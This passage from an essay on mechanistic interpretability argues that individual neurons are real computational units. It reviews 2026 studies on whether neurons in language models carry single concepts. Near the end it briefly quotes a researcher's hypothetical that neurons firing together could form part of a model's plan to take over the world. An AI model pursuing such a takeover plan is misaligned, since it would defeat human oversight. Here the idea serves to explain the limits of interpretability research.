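We could avoid choosing among maps if a network's own operations picked out certain parts, and in one respect they do pick out individual neurons. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a non-linear rule to it, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The rule applies to each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before applying it changes what the network does. Suppose two neurons have the sums 3 and −1. The rule turns them into 3 and 0. If we first replace them with their total and their difference, 2 and 4, the rule changes neither, and converting back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

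In a language model, each neuron of this kind then multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to a running total that all the layers share (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So individual neurons are real units of the computation regardless of who studies the model, though this doesn't show that each neuron represents one thing.

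For years most researchers thought that individual neurons didn't represent single concepts. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate models that re-describe a network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features depend on the trained map from the network's activity to the features.

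Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those from autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata looked at positive and negative activity separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a neuron has one main job in about 90 per cent of cases and two related jobs in about 7 per cent.

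These figures depend on what counts as one job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed things, since it also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell. Another of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This could count as one job with offshoots or as several jobs with a shared history. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello network, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. Cammarata himself says the percentage changes with the standard.

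In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss (prediction error) rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of what individual neurons do. A model that read a description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, as opposed to random text. This is the kind of evidence Geiger and colleagues ask for, because a description that only fitted the examples its author had seen would not predict new ones.

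We also learn more about a neuron by looking at its effects as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The concept a neuron contributes also stays roughly the same across most layers. A neuron that seems to mix several contents when we study only its inputs can therefore have a single content for the layers that use it.

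Even so, a list of what each neuron does may leave out what several do together. Nanda's example, in the Hindustan Times, is that the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In the trained network for comparing two pairs, B₁ didn't correspond to any group of neurons until Geiger and his colleagues rotated the layer. To find a variable like that, we still need a map that combines neurons, and we have to decide which maps to allow. But a map that only adds up the contributions of a few neurons gives us much less room to build the answers into it.
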